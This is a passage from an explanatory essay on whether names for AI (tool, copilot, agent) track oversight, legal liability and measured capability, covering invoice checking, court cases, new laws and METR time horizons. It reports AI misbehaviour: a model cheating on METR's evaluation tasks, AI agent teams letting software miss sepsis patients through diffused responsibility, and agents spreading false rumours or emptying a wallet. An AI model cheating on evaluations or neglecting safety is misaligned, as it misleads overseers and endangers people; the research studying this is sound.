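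Mayer and colleagues call this masking. They also observed three other ways of explaining AI decisions, which they call showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. When experts could learn what their clients needed and fit the explanation to it, clients understood the decisions better and were more willing to accept them.

Masking harms oversight more than losing a few customers does. A consultant who sees a rejection that makes no sense may have found an error. If she covers it with an invented reason, neither the customer nor the bank learns about it, and the system can repeat it. Persuading clients to accept a decision also doesn't make the decision right, and an expert who is very good at explaining could make a bad system harder to challenge.

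Better explanations from the software may not solve this either. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged proposals for innovations. They could make worse decisions when the AI explained its reasoning than when it only gave a recommendation, because the explanations were persuasive. People checking an AI's recommendation need information to compare it with, such as past payments to the same supplier, more than they need an argument for accepting it.

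### Ten hours of checking in an eight-hour day

In the invoice case, the clerk may not have time to check every recommendation properly. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, enough to open the invoice, look up the supplier's recent payments and compare them. Checking 300 recommendations would then take ten hours. A clerk who works eight hours without a break can check 240 and has to approve the other 60 unread, or check all of them badly.

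The firm could hire more people, since checking everything would take one and a quarter clerks. It could also have the clerk check a random sample, or only the largest sums. The table covers a case in which 20 of the 300 invoices are large, including the one for $40,000, and the clerk spends ten minutes checking each large one.

| What the clerk checks | Time per day | Chance of examining the $40,000 invoice | Main weakness |
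|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for two minutes each | 10 hours | 80% if the clerk stops after eight hours | Attention fades, and the day is too short |
| A random 60, for two minutes each | 2 hours | 20% | Most wrong payments go out |
| The 20 largest, for ten minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 100% | Nobody sees errors in small invoices |
| The 20 largest and a random 60 of the rest | 5 hours 20 minutes | 100% | Most small errors still go out |

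Sampling is a good way to discover that a system makes mistakes, though it is unlikely to stop any particular one. Suppose 1% of the recommendations, or three a day, are wrong. A random daily sample of 60 has about an even chance of including at least one on any given day, and about a 96% chance over five working days. By then the firm has probably paid a dozen bad invoices, but it knows it has a problem and can start looking for the cause.

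If the firm checks only large sums, small errors add up. If the other 280 invoices average $500 and the firm pays 1% of them twice, it loses $1,400 a day until somebody notices, or more than $40,000 over 29 working days. A limit based on size also fails if the system splits a large invoice into small ones, like the system that did so only to reduce late-payment fees.

The combination in the last row leaves the clerk more than two and a half hours to call suppliers and follow up anything suspicious. It also makes blame easier to assign. The clerk is responsible if a large duplicate gets through, having had ten minutes to find it. Responsibility for a small one that gets through unsampled lies with the manager, who accepted that risk and should be able to show that he chose to.

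Ordinary software could compare every invoice's number, supplier and amount with past payments in seconds and send the clerk only the possible duplicates. The firm should do this, but an automatic check finds only the kinds of error somebody anticipated, so it doesn't replace the sample.

### Does it help to name one person?

Wiles and colleagues recommend making a person accountable for each AI agent's work. "Every agent is owned by a person," Wiles told HCAMag, and that person answers if the agent goes wrong. The MIT and BCG panel gave similar advice about decisions. The rule is appealing because, without it, everyone often assumes someone else is checking.

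As with the panel's advice, the rule works only if the named person has power over the system. The finance manager can reduce the clerk's load, and being named gives the manager a reason to do it. Naming the clerk would leave the clerk with just as many invoices and no more time.

A name also leaves most of the oversight undesigned. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, asks organisations to describe what the overseer is supposed to do and why, whom they report problems to, and what limits their resources. An organisation that tried to describe the clerk's resource limits would immediately have to address the ten hours.

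Some of the best evidence about naming one party comes from teams made up entirely of AI. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model. One agent in the team acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers. In the main task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

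The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. So a firm can't predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is or how well it behaves on its own.

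Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists have used this term since the 1960s for when people in a group fail to act on a problem that each would deal with alone. Agents in teams had been told to build their own parts, and they kept to them. They were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker in the news task.

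The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility for safety:

- They told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should correct any problem, wherever it came from.
- They told the programmers to report any concern to the project manager, which would decide what to do but could not edit the files itself.
- They had the project manager appoint one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file.

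Only the safety lead came close to solving the problem, and it worked well on three of the five models in the sepsis task. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document setting out what safety required. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

This supports a version of the rule about naming someone in which the named party also has the power to make the correction. Giving one party both the job and the power helped. Making everyone responsible failed, even though everyone had permission to act, and so did sending concerns to one party that could not make the correction itself.

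The experiment also shows that naming someone responsible doesn't work only through fear of punishment, since the safety lead was software and had no career to lose. The lead improved safety largely because its team tested the whole system and acted on the results. Blame may also motivate a human owner, but a firm that wants to find errors should start by assigning someone to look for them.

This result calls for some caution because all the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored. Teams of people may also behave differently. But the result applies directly to firms that supervise teams of AI agents, because the human in charge may hear nothing about a problem that every agent treated as outside its part of the job.

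### What each name asks of the people who design the checks

A firm that takes its metaphor for AI seriously can use it to plan oversight. Each metaphor implies some arrangement that must be in place before it is fair to rely on the person in charge.

| Framing | What the firm has to provide | With 300 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A trained user with enough time, and a maker who tests the product | A second clerk for part of the day, and proof from the developer that the system catches duplicates |
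| Exoskeleton | Someone who can judge the work without the AI's help | An experienced accountant who redoes a few matches by hand |
| Assistant | A limit on how much work arrives for signature | No more than 240 recommendations per clerk |
| Copilot | The power to halt the work, and software that raises doubts | A pause button, and past payments beside each new invoice |
| Colleague | A written division of duties, and a reviewer who owns the result | A named person for every check, including the one for duplicates |
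| Agent | Limits set in advance, good records, and review of exceptions | A ceiling on automatic payments, plus the 20 largest invoices and a random 60 |

The right-hand column is compatible with any name. A firm could do all six things and call the system Steve.

None of these arrangements proves that anyone is checking, but a firm can find out by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did. It could slip ten false duplicates into the 1,500 invoices the clerk sees each week, with a safeguard that cancels them before any money moves. At two minutes each, they would take 20 minutes of the clerk's week. A manager who learns that the clerk caught only four of the ten can't later defend himself by saying that a human approved the payment.

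## Do courts, laws and contracts follow the name?

So far, liability has seldom depended on what an AI system is called, and it doesn't always fall on whoever is to blame. In the few AI cases to date, judges have mostly ignored the seller's name for the system and asked what it did and on whose behalf. New laws in California and Europe take much the same approach. Names matter more in advertising, where they can mislead buyers, and in statutes that apply different rules to different categories.

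### A chatbot's bad advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and then applied for the reduced fare. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

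British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his reading of the argument, though people often attribute it to the airline.

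Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He wrote that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He applied the ordinary rules on careless statements and found that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, reasonable care and hadn't taken it. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

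Calling the chatbot an agent would not have protected Air Canada from liability, because a principal is normally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. But the case is a weak guide to harder ones, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the airline provided neither information about how its chatbot worked nor a copy of the contract terms it relied on.

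### Who the "agent" is in American law

American lawyers often start with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Judges frequently follow it, although it isn't a statute. It requires an agent to be a person, as Dalton Powell explains in an article on whether software could qualify, and treats a computer program as only an instrument. An essay in JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, quotes the rule that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a firm's AI agent orders 500 chairs, the firm has ordered them, much as if it had used a telephone.

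On this view, the software that companies sell as an "agent" is legally closer to a tool, but lawyers still borrow parts of agency law for it. The JOLT Digest essay discusses whether AI may use a customer's login on a website, and argues that the software should have the customer's access rights only as far as her task requires, which is how the law limits a human agent. *AI Agents and the Law*, a paper from 2025, finds that computer scientists and lawyers both worry about vague instructions, but that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with.

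The most important American case applies the word "agent" to the company that made the software, not to the software itself. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. He applied for one of the jobs at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination law applies to employers, but it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one, so his lawyers argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

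In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let that argument go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The agent in her ruling is the company. She repeatedly calls its software "tools", but this didn't protect Workday because her reasoning depended on which job the employers had handed over. Rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, so a company that does it for employers can be their agent, whether it uses software or people.

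Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet has no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider whose service delivers the rejections isn't the employer's agent either.

At the hearing, Lin had also asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that secretly programs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the vendor can't be an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that agency liability exists to fill this gap. The gap resembles the responsibility gap that Matthias described, except that here somebody clearly did wrong and the law only needs a way to hold them liable.

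### How much control is enough

An agent normally acts under the principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a principal needs only the right to control an agent and doesn't have to use it. Employers can switch features off, overrule individual results or end the contract. The right to end the contract proves little, since any customer can do that with any supplier, but the power to overrule a rejection is much better evidence. Chang also cites a section of the Restatement under which the parties' own label for their relationship isn't decisive, so a court can find that a vendor is an agent even if the contract calls it an "independent contractor".

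Systems that recommend applicants are harder to classify than systems that reject them. Chang classifies them by whether recruiters really consider the recommendation or almost always accept it. If recruiters almost never overrule the software, its vendor is an agent even though a human has the final say. Selling the software as a copilot with a human in command doesn't protect the vendor in that case.

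California adopted a similar approach in employment regulations that took effect in October 2025. They define an agent as a person who acts for an employer in a function the employer traditionally performs, including when that person uses an automated system. The regulations make the approach much more secure in California than a single preliminary ruling would. The regulator and Mobley's lawyers both finished their texts after Lin had ruled, so the three aren't very independent, though Chang treats their agreement as strong evidence from three independent drafters.

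No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In 2024, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of facts suggesting intent, but kept those about discriminatory effects. In May 2025, she allowed the age claims to proceed for applicants nationwide, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026, she mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the case (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says the claims are false. Chang, writing in September, expected the next major stage, a ruling on the evidence, within a few years.

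### Rules that apply whatever the name

California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The governor approved the bill that October, and the rule has applied since 1 January 2026. Labour unions supported the bill, while the state's chamber of commerce and the technology group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis.

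The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it covers a simple tool as well as an agent that works overnight. But it only stops developers from arguing that the system acted on its own. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. When a system chooses its own methods, the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm may rest on much the same evidence as the barred one, but it is better for victims because the developer has to explain what it tested.

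English law has no equivalent statute, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, has published a non-binding statement on how existing law applies. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises it. AI isn't a legal person, and the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without them. The taskforce thinks the developer or deployer would very probably be liable for autonomous acts unless such acts were unforeseeable. A company that advertises its product's independence therefore can't expect to pay less when the product causes harm. Users can lose part of their compensation if they ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

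The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, like the kettle in the tool metaphor. The directive dates from October 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the directive makes producers strictly liable for defects in software, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. This includes defects that arise because the system kept learning after it was sold. If a producer refuses a court order to hand over technical evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive gives many victims someone to sue, but it leaves open Matthias's question about who is to blame for what a learning machine does.

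The directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to their property and lost data, but a business can't use it to recover money. The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on fault in AI cases, but announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, must design them so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. They must also help the people overseeing these systems guard against the automation bias that investigators found in some pilots. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Authority matters most here, because a bank that makes an employee explain loan decisions she can't change would have trouble presenting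 her as the human overseer.

Companies were due to start following these rules on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay applies to every high-risk system, whether its seller calls it an assistant or an agent.

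### When the name is part of the sale

A name can still create liability if it misleads customers. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since the cars needed a driver who kept watching the road, as Tesla's website said. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing broke state law, and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing.

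Pilots also have to watch an aircraft's autopilot, so the name was arguably accurate for anyone who knew how autopilots work, but many car buyers don't know this. The case concerned what the name led buyers to believe, which Lakoff and Johnson would call its entailments. It didn't decide who was responsible for any crash.

Advertising can also be evidence of what a product does. Workday's website said its software could reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" ("dispositioning" is human-resources jargon for settling an application's outcome). Lin cited the phrase when she found it plausible that employers had delegated decisions to the software. In June 2026 Workday said its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". Chang suggests that applicants could also use a vendor's claims about hours saved to argue that recruiters approve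 recommendations without really reviewing them. A company that advertises both time savings and human control may have to explain to a judge how its customers save time while still reviewing the recommendations.

Terms of use tend to promise much less than the advertising. Microsoft presented Copilot in 2023 as help with serious office work. But its terms for the consumer version, in force from October 2025, said Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and added, "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice." After reporters noticed this in April 2026, Microsoft said the entertainment phrase was left over from an earlier product and would be changed. Businesses that buy Copilot for their staff have separate contracts, so the phrase never described the office product, though both products are called Copilot.

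OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, advertising that it could do tasks for people "using its own computer". The company's general terms at the time required users to evaluate output, with human review "as appropriate", before using or sharing it. A user can review a draft letter this way, but if the agent has already sent the letter or bought the ticket, it is too late. The terms suited an assistant whose boss approves everything, and they left the user responsible for work that an agent might finish without showing anyone.

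Contract terms can decide who pays between a vendor and its customer, but they don't usually bind outsiders. According to Chang, Workday and its customers negotiate indemnities, which are promises by one side to cover the other's losses. An indemnity might make an employer repay Workday, or Workday repay an employer, but it wouldn't take away a rejected applicant's right to sue.

### "Decide" and "score"

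Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to bills in which AI "makes" decisions. It argues that this wording blurs the difference between producing an output and choosing to act on it, and makes the result look like the machine's judgement when people chose the data, goals and thresholds. It recommends verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of stating that "AI verifies identity", a law could name the contractor, the face-matching program it uses, the program's maker and the standard it was tested to.

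Naming the people involved is good practice when drafting a law, but it is less clear that human-like verbs let companies escape responsibility. Brookings gives no case in which a defendant won because a statute said that AI decides. California's law allows for the possibility that AI caused harm "autonomously", but forbids defendants from using that as an excuse.

In Mobley's case the advice could have helped the defendant. Workday was a possible agent because its software allegedly took part in decisions, while the spreadsheet maker was not because its product took no part in them. If everyone had to say that software only "scores" applicants, Workday could more easily argue that the employers made every decision. Lin could still have asked what happened to applicants with low scores, and asking that seems to protect them better than choosing either verb.

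On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter reported that the order left the legal definition unchanged, so statutes about AI still covered the same systems. Any influence the new term has will probably come from what officials and voters imagine when they hear it.

### Pomeranians and wolves

All these rules need a person or company to hold responsible. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors expect that some AI agents won't have one. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they argue that such agents create a gap in liability, either because the principal is hidden or, "more worryingly", because there is none. They compare these agents to earlier non-human actors that sometimes acted on someone's behalf and sometimes didn't.

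Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has developed a related scheme with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, with "domesticated" meaning how closely they are tied to someone who controls them.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear owner** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pitbull: a military AI system |
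| **No clear owner** | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock thinks an AI agent could become like a wolf if thousands of layers of agents instruct each other until no one can trace the harm to a person. It could also become something like a stray dog if its owner sets it running and forgets about it.

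English law has long sorted animals in this way. The Charter of the Forest combined a physical limit on dogs with a fine for owners who ignored it. People who lived in a royal forest had to have three claws cut from a dog's forefoot so that it couldn't chase the king's deer, and the owner of an uncut dog paid three shillings. Weinstock suggests something similar for AI. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital collar that identifies its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

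The modern equivalent is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the Act so that a user who knew an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable without further proof of fault. It also identifies the main difficulty, which is that if an agent misbehaves only rarely and at random, its user may have no way to know it is dangerous, whereas everyone knows that a tiger is.

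Sorting agents this way would make liability depend on the category, which is the opposite of Lin's approach. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) observes that under animal law the owner answers for harm done by an owned animal, while nobody answers for harm done by a feral one. A company whose agent had escaped would then want the court to class it as feral. The scheme would need a rule that whoever released the agent remains its owner, as Bryson's rule about letting a system run autonomously would require. Far fewer agents would then count as feral, since most that seem to have no owner probably have one who is hard to find. The collar helps to find those owners.

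For agents that really have no owner, Weinstock raises the possibility of legal personhood, or something like incorporation, so that a victim could sue the agent itself, which would need money to pay damages. Claudio Zucca's economic objection, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and leave each with very little capital. Many would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once, which is when a shared insurance fund is least able to pay. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentive matters most. The argument supplies the economics behind Bryson's worry about shell companies, and it makes personhood look like a poor way to compensate victims.

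### Who pays for the second payment

The firm should first ask the supplier to return the $40,000, since a supplier normally has to return money paid to it by mistake. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the firm may try to recover the money from the developer, but much of the law described here won't help. The European directive doesn't cover a business's lost money, the ruling against Workday depends on discrimination statutes, and matching invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act.

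In California, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying the system acted autonomously. It wouldn't need that defense, because it could point to the clerk's click and argue that the firm was largely at fault for arranging 300 approvals a day. The firm could reply that the developer had advertised the system as a way to get through 300 invoices a day.

The contract would probably matter most. Suppose it limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, and the firm pays $12,000 a year. Even if the developer was entirely at fault, the firm would usually recover no more than $12,000 and lose the other $28,000, whether the brochure said "tool" or "agent". Before signing, the firm could have asked for a higher limit and for a written promise that the system checks every invoice against past payments.

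## Do changes of name follow changes in what AI can do?

A product's name rarely decides who is held responsible for a mistake, but buyers could still learn something about the product from it. If sellers switch from "copilot" to "agent" only when their software can work alone, the new name is evidence of what the software can do. But if they switch because "agent" sells better, buyers who check the software's work less because of the name are making a mistake.

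### What each answer predicts

If names follow capability, a new name should appear after a measured improvement, systems with similar abilities should have similar names, and sellers should return to more modest names when their systems disappoint.

Sellers also have reasons to change a name that have nothing to do with capability. A new name attracts attention. A name that implies the customer is in charge may seem useful to the seller if something goes wrong, even though courts have mostly disregarded such names. And "employee" can make a price look low. If these reasons matter most, we would expect sellers to adopt names before the software can do what they imply, and to use different names for the same software with different audiences.

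The prediction about timing is a weaker test than it looks, because AI has improved so steadily that a name adopted in almost any month will follow some improvement. Better evidence comes from periods when measured capability barely changed, and from systems with different names but the same abilities. Finding either requires a measure of capability that covers several years.

### How METR computes a time horizon

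The best-known measure of this kind is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The measure uses human working time to indicate how difficult a task the model can manage.

To calculate a time horizon, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had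 no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to them:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are the numbers that best fit that model's results. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

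A hypothetical model with a = 6 and b = 1 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes, so it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. Its chance falls to 27% for a 128-minute task and rises to 80% for a task of about 24 minutes.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of 50 minutes, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's latest update, published in November 2026, uses a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

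### What the horizon leaves out

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR explicitly rejects the conclusion that someone can leave such a model alone for a week. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A model also fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who doesn't know which third a new task belongs to has to check the result. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about an hour for 80%.

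The estimates for the strongest models are also rough. METR corrected an error in its calculations at the start of March. Two days later, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She added that the true value could plausibly be between 5.3 and 66 hours, because the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither estimate reliable.

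The trend is more reliable than any single estimate of the time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treats the human task times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is tolerable when comparing horizons with product names, because the horizon has grown by a factor of thousands.

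The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble office work. Most are self-contained, and a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests for its own researchers, the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same exercise, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. But judgement is difficult to score, and METR's update included few tasks that require it. In the full title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

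In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff had given to AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are approximate because he inferred METR-style values for the models from a different index. Still, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

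### Names and horizons since 1992

Researchers had the names long before there was a horizon to measure. Mark Weiser attacked "interface agents" at a 1992 event at the MIT Media Lab. Litt mentions that the organisers put a human butler on stage there to represent one.

The table pairs some of the best-known names since then with METR's 50% horizon for a leading model of about the same date. The products do not always use these models. The last horizon comes from the larger set of tasks, and METR estimated how long people take to do most of them.

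| Date | Name | What the product did | Horizon of a model from about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Interface agent, butler | Mostly a research goal | None |
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot | Suggested code as a programmer typed | 9 seconds (GPT-3, 2020) |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's Copilot for office software | Drafted text and analyses for the user to keep or discard | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | "Software engineer" (Devin), "digital workers" (Lattice) | Devin wrote software, and Lattice planned employee records for AI | 4 minutes (Claude 3 Opus, March) |
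| July 2025 | ChatGPT's agent mode | Carried out tasks on its own computer | Nearly 2 hours (o3, April) |
| February 2026 | Exoskeleton (Kasava) | Pointed out risks in code for people to deal with | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| September 2026 | Personal agents (OpenAI's Dots), Autopilot (Microsoft) | Dots browsed, sent email and bought things, and Autopilot stayed on all the time | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra and others) |

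OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans. Fortune reported that December that Dots could act without being asked, through any accounts the user had connected.

### The case that names follow capability

The move from copilot to agent fits the measurements well. Between March 2024 and April 2025, the horizon in the table grew about thirtyfold, from four minutes to nearly two hours, and ChatGPT gained an agent mode that summer. The meanings of the words fit too. Describing a nine-second task takes longer than doing it, so there is little to gain from delegating it. A user who directs every step of a two-hour task loses most of the benefit of delegating, so it makes sense to hand over the goal and review the result.

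People with no AI product to sell have also changed what they call AI because it improved. Nielsen and Mollick both gave up the intern metaphor in 2024, saying the models had become too capable for it.

Qi, a physicist at Stanford, suggests in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) that AI stops being a tool and becomes a collaborator when it contributes as much to a project as a graduate student would. If people based names on capability, they would agree on a standard like this first and then apply the name to whatever met it.

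By that standard, AI already deserves to be called a collaborator in parts of mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement mentions that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met what the institute calls its employee standard. So models from the same family can be good enough to work with mathematicians but not good enough for a job at a small research institute, and no single name can follow abilities this uneven.

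### A year with new names and the same horizon

The name "AI employee" is harder to explain by capability. In METR's current figures, GPT-4 from March 2023, the version released that November, and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024 all have a horizon of four minutes. By this measure, a year of development brought almost no improvement across these models. Yet Microsoft renamed its chatbot Bing Chat as Copilot during 2023, and in 2024 vendors were offering AI products as "software engineers" and "sales representatives".

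Better models did arrive later in 2024, before Lattice announced its digital workers, but the improvement may have been smaller than their horizons suggest. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI, and found that the tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard. Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a model with a horizon of 15 minutes was only slightly more capable than one with a horizon of four.

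A defender of the vendors could answer that Devin was more than a model, because its maker added software for planning, running and testing code. METR gives models tools too, but a company that builds for one job can probably get more out of the same model than a general test does. BNY's payments system shows that software can do a narrow job well enough for a bank to keep it.

That defence works for buyers who expect the AI to do a narrow job, but not for the name "software engineer", which most people take to mean someone who can take on whatever the team needs. If the best models of late 2026 don't meet Epoch's employee standard, those of 2024 didn't either, and the name came at least two years too early.

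The much older uses of "agent" are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that names follow capability. In 1992 the word described something researchers hoped to build, and the audience could see that the butler was a man. "Artificial intelligence" also began as a name for a goal. John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a proposal for a summer project in 1956. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term even then, because it tied together several unrelated problems, appealed to funders and set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Her account shows that the need for funding influenced the field's vocabulary from the start. But a name for a goal has to come before the achievement, and funders know that the thing doesn't exist yet, unlike customers, who assume that it does.

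### Why the exoskeleton came back

Kasava published its exoskeleton essay in February 2026, the same month that METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at many hours. If names simply followed the time horizon, a metaphor in which the software never acts alone should have been disappearing by then.

One explanation is commercial, since Kasava sells software that leaves the decisions to people.

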